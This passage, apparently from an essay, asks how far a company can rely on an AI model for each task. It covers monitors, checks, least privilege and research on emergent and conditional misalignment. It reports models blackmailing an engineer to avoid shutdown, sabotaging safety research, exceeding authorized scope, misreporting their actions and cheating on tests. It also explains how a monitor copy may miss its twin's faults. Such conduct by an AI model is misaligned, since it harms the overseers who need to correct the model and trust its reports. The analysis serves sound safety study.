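Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. Trust has high functional specificity if it varies with the capabilities of particular functions instead of the whole system, as when a driver uses a car's cruise control but switches off its automatic parking. It has high temporal specificity if it varies with changes in those capabilities over time. The trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s crew lacked temporal specificity. Their confidence matched the system's capabilities until it failed, but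 they remained just as confident for another day.

The translation works well for an autopilot, which has no aims beyond the purpose its designers gave it. A language model might have acquired aims its developers never intended, so knowing that the developers' purpose is good doesn't establish that the model's aims are. Process is also harder to assess. Lee and See expect operators to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand, but hardly anybody at a pump maker could explain how a language model arrives at a line of code. In practice the manager has far more evidence about performance than about process or purpose, and performance is mainly evidence of ability.

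### What the two kinds of monitor rest on

Overseers usually trust a model as a monitor because its abilities are limited and it has a long record of good work. They might choose an older or smaller model that they have used for years and that they doubt could plan anything elaborate. The monitor has to be capable enough to recognize harm in another model's work but too weak to plan such harm itself.

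A model can meet both requirements, just as a proofreader can find mistakes in a novel she could never have written. But meeting both gets harder as the worker's code becomes more sophisticated, because the monitor needs more ability to follow it, and every gain in ability weakens the case that the monitor couldn't do harm. At some point, there may be no model able enough to follow the code but too weak to do harm. The claim that the monitor can't do harm also has to cover approving code it should have flagged, which takes less planning than writing harmful code.

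"Trusted" is thus a slightly odd word for such a monitor, because people seldom say they trust someone on the grounds that he lacks the ability to harm them. A weak monitor could qualify even if it had terrible values. Excellent values might not be enough to qualify a strong monitor unless somebody could show that it had them. Overseers could in principle trust a monitor for its good values, but while nobody can verify a model's alignment, they mostly have to rely on weakness and experience.

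The reasons for relying on an untrusted monitor are its ability and the checks on its work. It may be as capable as the model it monitors, or even a copy of it. That lets it understand the work, but it also means that nobody can rely on it for being too weak to do harm. At the pump maker, the model that reviews code from another copy of itself is an untrusted monitor. The company could have a programmer reread some of the code the model approves. If she is good at her job, the arrangement can work without anybody knowing the model's aims, although her checks will take up some of the time the company hoped to save.

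The two arrangements also fail in different ways. The company runs the checks on an untrusted monitor, so it can test them, pay for better ones, and notice when the programmer falls behind. It has much less control over how capable a trusted monitor is. A developer may release an improved version under a similar name, and a technician may install it because it catches more bugs. The monitor then no longer has the limited ability that was the main reason for calling it trusted.

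### How quickly incapacity can lapse

In December 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two later OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

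AISI had seen rapid progress before. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards when it tested them on the range, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. But this is the right way to test whether a model is incapable of an attack. A model that refuses to break into a network may well be able to do it, and a company that counts on the refusal is relying on the model's training or on a filter, either of which could fail on its own.

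Suppose a company had decided that GPT-5.6 Sol could safely work on a network because it couldn't break through the network's defenses. Given the model's results on the range, that would have been sensible. But if the company had then upgraded to GPT-6 Astra and kept the same reasoning, it would have been badly wrong, and it couldn't have predicted from Sol's complete lack of success that the change was close. Anyone who relies on a model's inability to do something therefore has to test every new version before it starts work.

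The results don't suggest that the newer models would attack an employer. By OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the older generation. But a company that upgraded could no longer rely on the model being unable to break in, which outsiders could test fairly directly by asking it to try. The company would have to rely on the model's values instead, which are much harder to judge.

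Having several grounds for relying on a model is safer if they are independent. Lee and See report research showing that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. But a gain in ability can remove two grounds together. A model that becomes able to cause a harm may also become able to hide it, so the same upgrade can end its incapacity and make the checks on it ineffective. Evidence about the model's motives or values would be a more useful second ground than checks, because greater skill doesn't by itself change what a model is trying to do.

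### Whether anyone can trust a model, or only rely on it

Some philosophers would object to calling this trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He lists five components of trust between people: the trustor is confident that the other person will do something, believes them competent to do it, is vulnerable if they don't, could feel betrayed, and expects them to act from goodwill or a commitment to the relationship. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions, but thinks it fails the last two because it feels nothing for the people who depend on it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

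One account of trust leaves out motives and treats trust as a rational prediction. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he is afraid of legal sanctions. They can rely on him to behave, and might be disappointed if he stopped, but if they understand why he behaves, they have what the Yamagishis call assurance rather than trust.

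Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. A model that translates manuals, writes code and reviews it isn't narrow in that sense. This doesn't refute his argument, which depends on feelings and responsibility, because having more skills doesn't give a model either one.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the demand for goodwill as too human-centered. They say that something is trustworthy to do a task to the extent that it is disposed to fulfill its obligations to do that task. An artifact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from what its designers intended, and others from the past successes that explain why people keep making things of that kind. When the two conflict, the past successes take priority. For example, a cancer-diagnosis system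 might be unable to recognize simple tumors because of its design. Simion and Kelp consider it untrustworthy even though it works as designed, because such systems stay in use due to their success at recognizing tumors.

In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Fei Song argues that trustworthiness requires goodwill, so today's AI can only be reliable, though Song can still make sense of trust in the wider networks of people and machines around it. Kelp and Simion (2024) respond in *Trustworthy AI* with an example from Katherine Hawley. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His coworkers may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to hold it against him if he doesn't, because he never had a duty to. Kelp and Simion argue that a machine's function does create a standard to hold it to, so people can be entitled to expect it to meet that standard, rather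 than merely predict that it will. If that is all betrayal requires, they see nothing absurd in saying that an AI could betray someone.

Kelp and Simion's account suits trusting a model for some tasks and not others because it starts with being trustworthy to do a particular thing. It also covers hidden aims without referring to feelings. A model that would steal as soon as the accountant stopped looking isn't disposed to pay people correctly, even if it has never stolen anything. But a great deal depends on how one describes the task. Critics pointed out that YouTube's recommendation system might be perfect at its job of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy to keep people watching. Similarly, a code reviewer whose job is to clear the queue by Friday could be trustworthy to do that while letting bugs through.

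Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that existing accounts either restrict trustworthiness to full agents or reduce it to reliability. They look for a position between the two and propose judging AI the way people judge institutions. In their view, a trustworthy system is competent at its assigned task, responds to the morally important facts of the setting where people use it, and publicly provides evidence of both. By "system" they mean the technology together with the institution around it, which makes it easier to believe that the system can respond to moral facts. A benefits office can treat applicants fairly because of its rules, staff and appeals process, even if its software cares about nothing.

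Purves and colleagues apply this only to systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm. None of the pump maker's four tasks involves such a decision, so on their account the model would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy for any of them. Their requirement of public evidence is still useful here. If a manager had to show other people her reasons for letting the model change the payment system, she would soon notice if those reasons were all about how well it translates.

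The dispute over whether a machine can have good values in a sense that deserves the word "trust" affects the division of tasks less than its intensity might suggest. Whichever side is right, ability, incapacity, the lack of a motive and checks are all reasons to rely on a model. Ryan could accept these reasons and let the manager give the model the manuals but not the payroll. For the manager's purposes, the model doesn't need to have good values in the disputed sense. She wants to know what it would do with an unwatched payment system, and a machine can pursue an aim without feeling anything about it.

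The manager also can't ignore motives by agreeing only to rely on the model rather than trust it. Ryan associates reliability with past performance, but past performance alone would be a poor guide for the sexist employer's staff. If the government were about to repeal the law that restrains him, they would need to know why he had behaved well so far. Similarly, the manager needs to know why the model has behaved well before she removes a check on it.

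Ryan's position does matter for responsibility. He worries that calling AI trustworthy will help the companies that make and use it escape blame. If the model sends a month's wages to the wrong account, the employees should be able to hold a person or a company responsible. "We trusted the model" is a weak excuse for whoever decided the payments didn't need checking.

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, however, Viehoff (2023) points out that people who refuse to speak of trust in machines also make it harder to speak of distrusting them, though he thinks either usage would work if everybody understood and shared it. A programmer who says he distrusts the model with the payroll may be giving his manager a useful warning, and she should ask him why before objecting to the word.

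## How work is divided by task, and what the division assumes

The manager has to assign work even if she puts off deciding whether "trust" is the right word for her model. For each task, she can let the model work unchecked, pay somebody to check its work, or not give it the task. Her choice depends on both the model and the money at stake, and simple arithmetic can separate their effects.

### A rule for each task

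Let *b* be the benefit of having the model do a task once, *p* the probability that it does something harmful, and *L* the loss if the harm goes through. A check costs *c* and has a miss rate of *m*. Unchecked use costs *pL* on average. Checked use costs *c + mpL*, because the company pays for every check and still suffers the harms that the check misses. The company should choose the cheaper option, but not give the model the task if *b* is smaller than both costs.

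Suppose that *b* is $200, *p* is 0.1 percent, *c* is $4 and *m* is 20 percent for every task at the pump maker, so that only the loss differs:

| Task | Loss from a harmful failure | Cost unchecked | Cost checked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a manual | $1,000 | $1 | $4.20 | Leave unchecked |
| Writing routine code | $10,000 | $10 | $6 | Check |
| Changing the payment system | $1 million | $1,000 | $204 | Refuse |

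Even with a check, the payment work would bring in $200 and cost $204. On these figures, a check is worth buying once the possible loss exceeds $5,000, and the company should refuse any task where the possible loss exceeds $980,000. The safety instructions for the high-pressure valve are also translation, but they might well belong in the bottom row.

The manager reached three different decisions while assuming that the model is equally likely to fail at all three tasks, so the division comes entirely from the stakes. Trust would affect the division through *p*, the probability that the model does harm. If she had good evidence that the model does harm in only 1 payment job in 100,000, the payment work would carry the same expected harm as the routine code, and she could let the model do it with a check.

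Reviewing code, the model's fourth task, has no row of its own because it is the check on the work in another row. The price of the review is *c*, and *m* measures its quality. A model might review a script for 10 cents instead of a programmer's $4, and at that price it could miss up to 59 percent of harmful code before the programmer became better value. With $1 million at stake, the price of the check hardly matters. Cutting it from $4 to 10 cents would save $3.90 per job, while cutting the miss rate from 20 to 10 percent would save $100.

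The rule doesn't account for good scripts that the checker wrongly rejects. Rejecting 2 percent of good scripts would lose about $4 of benefit per script, which would wipe out the advantage of checking routine code. The rule also uses averages, which obscure the risk of a single failure that costs $1 million. A company with $300,000 in the bank may go out of business before its losses average out, so it should be more cautious than the table suggests.

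### What trust saves

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis described controls similarly in their 2007 paper. They wrote that when the risk in a situation exceeds the trustor's trust, a control system can lower the perceived risk to a level that the trust can cover. For example, if a check lowers the expected loss on a piece of routine code from $10 to $2, a manager who would accept $2 but not $10 can go ahead. The same check would lower the expected loss on payment work from $1,000 to $200, which may still be far more than she would accept.

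How much a firm spends on controls depends partly on whether it doubts a partner's competence or its integrity. In *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2018) pooled 150 samples covering 37,366 organizations in lasting relationships with other firms, such as joint ventures. They compared trust in a partner's competence with trust in its integrity, which included its motives. They also separated the cost of negotiating and drafting a contract from the cost of monitoring each other, haggling over changes and settling disputes once the work has begun.

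Integrity mattered far more for the later costs. A one-standard-deviation rise in integrity-based trust was associated with a fall of 0.51 standard deviations in those costs, compared with 0.05 for competence-based trust. Connelly and colleagues estimate that this could save about $1.7 million on a $100 million contract, compared with $170,000 for competence. Both kinds of trust had small effects on the cost of drawing up a contract. Integrity-based trust lowered it by 0.07 standard deviations, while competence-based trust raised it by 0.08, perhaps because a firm that thinks its partner is skillful wants to do more kinds of business with it and so has more to write down.

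Part of their explanation is that people treat a single theft as proof that somebody is a thief, but don't treat a single botched job as proof of incompetence. They also argue, like Sitkin and Roth, that only trust in a partner's integrity carries over from one area of business to the next. This would account for the savings fairly well, because a firm has to inspect everything if it doubts its partner's honesty, but only the welds if it doubts its partner's welding.

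But Connelly and colleagues did not know how many of the relationships covered more than one area of business, so the idea that trust carries over from one area to another remains a theory. Some of the measures may also overlap. In one survey, sometimes needing to be cautious with a supplier counted as a sign of low integrity-based trust, and cautious buyers presumably monitor more. Causation could also run the other way, since years of haggling would make most firms think less of a partner's character.

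Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it concerns how much money trust saves, and a firm can save money by trusting a partner that doesn't deserve it. With a favorable view of the model's values, the pump maker would spend less on checks for every task, so it has a reason to be suspicious of that view.

### Limiting what the model can reach

A company can also reduce the possible loss by limiting access. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his flights. The reservation agent doesn't need the list to do his job, so the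 airline may withhold it even if he is honest.

Least privilege limits the damage from accidents and errors. If somebody misuses a privilege, it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine. The company can apply it without taking any view of the model's aims. Suppose the pump maker lets the model pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than $10,000 in total before an accountant looks at the account. If the limit holds, *L* falls from $1 million to $10,000 and the payment work costs the same as routine code, because most of the danger came from the permissions the company had attached to the task.

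Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access unless somebody has granted it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who needs access and will complain, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed for years.

For more dangerous operations they suggest a lock with two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Separation of duties applies the same idea to a whole procedure, and accountants used it long before computers. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to commercial computer security in a 1987 paper, arguing that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, the military's main concern. In a purchase, for example, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and another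 authorizes the payment. An employee who did all three could record a delivery that never happened and authorize payment to a friend. Clark and Wilson accepted that the method fails if the employees collude.

When work is divided by task, separation of duties matters because a combination of permissions can be harmful even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the model can read the personnel files, which it needs for the scripts that fill in weekly reports, and can also send finished manuals to an outside printer. Reading a file changes nothing and a manual contains no secrets, but a model with both permissions could send everyone's bank details outside the organization.

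Saltzer and Schroeder describe a subtler case. To learn whether a user named O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether he is on the list of people with access, whether he can change that list, and whether he can change the rules about who may change it. A model that writes routine code could likewise gain access it wasn't given if one of its scripts manages the company's passwords.

The manager applies the decision rule to one task at a time, so she will miss losses of this kind unless she also estimates *L* for combinations of tasks. She could go through the six pairs that four tasks make in an afternoon, but twenty permissions make 190 pairs, not counting groups of three.

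### Limiting what the model knows

The manager may have no sensible value for *p* when a model's aims are unknown. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out what to do without one. They consider a designer who must decide which people get a treatment that helps some and harms others. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which individuals. An AI with enough data could identify them, but it is either fully aligned, with the same goal as the designer, or fully misaligned, with the opposite goal.

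The designer can limit this AI by fixing how many people in each group get the treatment and by restricting how much the AI's data can reveal about who would benefit. The designer then balances the best case against the worst, choosing how much weight to give the worst case without assigning a probability to misalignment.

One of the paper's examples, scaled up to 900 patients, has 400 whom the treatment would help and 500 whom it would harm. Each patient helped scores +1 and each patient harmed scores −1. If the AI has unlimited information and must treat 400 people, an aligned AI treats the 400 who would benefit and scores +400, while a misaligned AI treats 400 who would be harmed and scores −400. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 values using the AI at −100, so they would do better to treat nobody, which scores 0.

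Now suppose the designer makes the data coarser, so that at least a third of the patients in every set the AI can distinguish would benefit. The AI may treat only 150 people. An aligned AI might still find 150 who benefit, for a score of +150. A misaligned one must include at least 50 who benefit, so the worst score is −50. With the same weights as before, the average score is now +25, and the cautious designer can use the AI after all.

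Capping the number of treatments would not have achieved this without the change to the data. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when information is unrestricted, each point of best-case gain comes with a point of worst-case loss, so a cap changes the size of the possible gain and loss but not the ratio between them. The pump maker's $10,000 limit does better only because it rules out large frauds while leaving most ordinary payments alone.

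Restricting the AI's information improves the terms because the designer can withhold one kind of data and provide the other. If the treatment is unlikely to help, the AI should have data that identifies people who clearly need it, but the designer may want to withhold data that identifies people it would clearly harm. If the treatment is likely to help, the advice is reversed, because the AI's job is then to find the few people who should not get it.

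A moderately cautious designer should also rely on the AI for some groups and not for others. In another example, the treatment would help 4 in 9 people aged 18 to 39, 7 in 10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1 in 10 of those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle group and finally the youngest. The closer a group's chance of benefiting is to even, the longer the designer should keep using the AI for it. Treating nobody over 75 is already right nine times in ten, so the AI has little to add there. Coarser data wouldn't offer much protection for that group either, because it can't guarantee that more than one in ten of the patients a misaligned AI chose would benefit.

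In this model, the AI has the same aims everywhere, and the designer doubts them equally for every group, young or old. So a manager who distrusts her AI's values can still have good reason to use it for some tasks, without guessing which hidden aim it might have. Good candidates are tasks where her own judgment is little better than a guess and where she can limit what a hostile AI could do with the information.

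Fudenberg and Liang make assumptions that are simpler than real cases. They treat a single decision, so the designer can't learn from the AI's past behavior, and they assume the AI is either perfectly loyal or perfectly hostile. They also let the designer set exactly how much the data reveals, but a pump maker that hands over a folder of invoices would struggle to say what a capable model could infer from them.

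### Where companies draw the line

AI developers have set quite different limits on what they trust a model to do. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could do more complex work with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about keeping to its authorized scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

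OpenAI withheld the model from the public for every purpose, even mild ones like translating a manual. It is hard to see how a division by task could have worked given those two faults. A model that exceeds its authorized scope may not stay within its assigned task, and a model that misreports its actions makes the record used to estimate *p* unreliable. A developer also can't foresee everything its customers will use a model for, whereas the pump maker knows its four tasks.

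The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same base model but differ in access. Anyone can use Fable, which has conservative safeguards, while a small group of partners can use Mythos without some of those restrictions. Fable's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November 2026 and invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

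Most of the doubt behind this division of tasks seems to be about the people who use the model rather than the model itself. A hospital laboratory and an anonymous customer may ask the same question about a virus, and the model's aims are the same in both conversations. In the decision rule, *p* includes the chance that a user wants to do harm, and Anthropic lowers that chance by vetting users. Vetting would not reduce the risk from a model with bad aims of its own.

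In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that sets limits for every task and puts human control above finishing the job. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A company that followed it would sometimes give up the $200 benefit of a task to avoid a loss that nobody had estimated. A month later, Nadella expressed the same general caution when he compared models with company insiders. A security department gives the payroll clerk and the receptionist different keys, but both must follow its rules, and it can take back either one's keys.

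### What the division takes for granted

The manager's dollar figures look exact only because somebody supplied values for *p* and *m*. To use the rule, she has to assume that she can estimate *p* for each task separately, that the record she bases the estimate on is accurate, and that the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's.

Estimating *p* from one task alone takes a lot of evidence. A model that did harm in 1 task in 1,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks in a row without harm, so a clean record of that length makes a higher rate unlikely but does not rule it out. Under the rule, the model could do the payment work unchecked only if *p* were below 1 in 200,000. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 600,000 harmless jobs, probably more than a pump maker will have in decades. The manager will therefore want to use evidence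 from the manuals and scripts, but she can do so only if the model's conduct there is a good guide to its conduct with money.

A company also counts only the failures it knows about. If its checks miss 20 percent of failures, it will record eight out of ten, and it can easily correct for the missing ones as long as the failures are accidents. But if the model behaves well whenever somebody is likely to look, the record will be clean and this correction won't help. Even genuine good conduct can be hard to interpret because, as Schoorman, Mayer and Davis warned, strong controls can hide whether a party is trustworthy.

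Multiplying *p* by *m* also assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss this worker's failures than anyone else's. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may overlook the same faults it would have introduced itself. If it misses more than 60 percent of them, a $4 check on routine code costs more than it saves. If it misses them all, the company spends an average of $14 per script on checks and losses, but believes it is spending $6. Without the check, it would have lost $10.

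## Whether a model's conduct carries over from one task to another

Since the manager will never see enough payment jobs to judge the model by those alone, she needs to know whether its good conduct with manuals and scripts carries over to payments. If it doesn't, the model has to earn her trust separately for each kind of task. If she catches the model lying in a manual, she also needs to know whether its dishonesty carries over, so she can decide whether to take away its other work.

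Psychologists argued for decades over whether a person's conduct in one setting predicts their conduct in another. AI researchers can test the same question more directly in models, because they can change how a model behaves on one task and then check whether its behavior on other tasks changes too.

### Traits and situations

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence on many traits and concluded that personality measures seldom correlate above about .30 with what a person does in a particular situation. A correlation of .30 accounts for only 9 percent of the differences in how people behave. Psychologists who became known as situationists argued that circumstances explain conduct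 better than character does.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics replied that the experiments were unsound, or that a sensible idea of character should allow for circumstances.

Seymour Epstein answered Mischel in 1979 by pointing out that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single question makes a poor exam. Suppose that honesty on any one task has a correlation of *r* with honesty on any other. A person's average honesty over *k* tasks then has a correlation with their average over *k* different tasks of

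*kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

If *r*, the correlation between conduct on two single tasks, is .30, then two ten-task averages correlate at .81, so psychologists can predict fairly well how honest somebody will be on the whole. But the manager wants to predict conduct on one new task, and a ten-task average correlates with that at only .49. Averaging over more tasks could not raise this correlation above .55.

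According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), the dispute eased partly because researchers found that most variation in trait-related behavior occurs within a person, from one moment to the next. A later account, Whole Trait Theory, treats a trait as a spread of behavior around a stable level. An act then has three ingredients:

*conduct = stable level + response to the situation + noise*

A long record on one task averages out the noise, but it can't separate a model's general disposition from one specific to that task. A clerk who has counted the till correctly for ten years may be honest in general, or only when counting the till.

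Mischel came to think that people have stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behavior", and he and Yuichi Shoda set out this view in 1995. A salesman might pad his expenses every month but never steal cash. His honesty varies from task to task, but anyone who knew the pattern could predict his behavior.

Some situations also reveal more than others. An employer learns little about a driver's caution by watching him stop at a red light, because nearly every driver does. Watching a model translate a manual may also reveal little, since the instructions are plain and the model gains nothing by breaking them.

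### Bad conduct that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for, without mentioning them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that when the model was then asked about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 percent of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct produces misconduct on unrelated subjects, is called emergent misalignment.

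Betley's team also trained models on two comparison sets. Secure code had no such effect. The same flawed code also had no such effect on ordinary questions when the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The team suggested that the request gave the flaws an innocent explanation. Similarly, picking a lock in front of students doesn't reflect badly on a locksmith's character, even though a burglar would make the same movements.

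Misbehavior that a model learns in fields other than code can also carry over to other tasks. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, which had learned to misbehave in medicine, finance and sport respectively. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, they gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a much larger count. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of misconduct with 3,202 test items, leaving out any item from the field of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

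*shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)*

If a model lied in 20 percent of cases before training and 60 percent after, the shift would be .50, which is the increase (.40) divided by the largest possible increase (.80). Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no shift.

The average shift was .565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, and .001 for the least, Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost skill, since it also did worse on ordinary tests of ability. Qwen's design kept the training method from reaching some of its parts, which may explain why it shifted so little. Model size made no clear difference. Deception shifted by at least a third of the maximum possible in seven of the eight models, though it was already common before the training. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose least.

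The kind of misconduct also varied widely. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had identical scores on the standard eight-question test for emergent misalignment. In 68 percent of those pairs, the models differed by more than .20 on at least one of the eight kinds of misconduct. After training that looked equally harmful, one model might flatter users while another expresses bigotry. So even when misconduct spreads, what a model does wrong on one task may not reveal what it will do wrong on the next.

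Researchers disagree about why the effect happens. One explanation is that a model learns how various kinds of character behave from its original training text, and that rewarding bad code makes it act more like a character who would write it. Others stress the intent that the examples imply, as with the security class, or features of the training process itself. If the first explanation is right, a model's misconduct spreads for much the same reason that people's doubts spread in Sitkin and Roth's theory when a colleague violates a fundamental value. But the misconduct spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how well it would answer that question afterwards, which suggests that the model was already more vulnerable on some subjects.

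These experiments don't quite match the manager's position. Betley's team knew that the model had learned to write flawed code, because they had trained it to. If the manager finds a security flaw in a script, it may be an honest mistake, which isn't a sign of bad character in code any more than in German. Emergent misalignment gives her much more reason to worry about the payroll if she has good evidence that the model planted the flaw than if it merely overlooked it.

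### Bad conduct that keeps to one setting

Developers who find harmful examples in their training data can dilute them with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested how well this works by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish and contained something poisonous. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions. When the researchers changed one question so that the speaker was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3 percent of the answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry.

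The same effect was stronger with flawed code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 percent flawed code and 80 percent good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code. The subject of the question hadn't changed, so the format alone caused the increase.

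If the pump maker had bought such a model and read 100 of its ordinary answers, she would have had at least a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong. Her impression of those answers would be accurate, because the model does behave well in that setting, but it would badly mislead her about the other one. This is an extreme form of Mischel and Shoda's "if this situation, then that behavior." An accountant might steal only from clients he dislikes, but it would be very strange for him to turn vicious whenever somebody handed him a form with a particular layout.

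The misconduct also doesn't stay narrow once something triggers it. When somebody mentioned the sea, the model in the recipe experiment gave the same broad range of harmful answers as a model with ordinary emergent misalignment, not just recommendations for bad fish. The manager therefore can't assume that a fault limited to one setting will be small.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a case closer to how companies build models. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, and around the same time began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. The researchers then gave the models safety training made up of chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this training removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but that up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an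 agent, using tools and taking actions by itself.

This is probably the most useful result for the manager, because her four tasks include both chat-like work and agent work. Translation is much like chat, since the model takes in text and returns text, while changing the payment system is agent work. A model with the faults that MacDiarmid's team found could translate manuals without error for years and still be dangerous if it worked on the payroll.

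### Teaching good conduct

A model that behaves well in chats may not behave well as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But in fictional dilemmas where the Claude 4 models acted as agents, they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

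The researchers tried several ways to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averaged results across three kinds of dilemma, in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They measured training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training | Amount of data | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
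| Similar examples, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data in the last row looks quite different from the test. A person asks for help when breaking a rule would get them something they reasonably want, and the model talks it through with them. The model uses no tools and has nothing at stake. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

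The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct on the audit. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but, in situations unlike its training, misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

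Two models could score equally well on task A, but the score could be good evidence about task B for one and almost worthless for the other, depending on how each model achieved it. Similarly, a student who memorizes last year's chemistry exam gets a better mark without learning much chemistry, so the mark becomes a worse guide to what the student knows.

The added training worked only when the advice in it was good. In one step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. Without that step, the misconduct rate on the test was 19 percent, barely lower than with no added training. The researchers think reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of good behavior do. This is plausible, since a clerk who knows why two people must sign a check can work out what to do about bank transfers, but the researchers admit they don't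 fully understand their results.

OpenAI has found that training a model to behave well in one field can improve its conduct in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained two models on data that was 95 percent identical. For the remaining 5 percent, one model earned rewards for traits like honesty and caution in conversations about health. It did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points. On impossible programming problems, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from .136 to .400, which is a big improvement but still too low for most people to trust the model with a job like bookkeeping.

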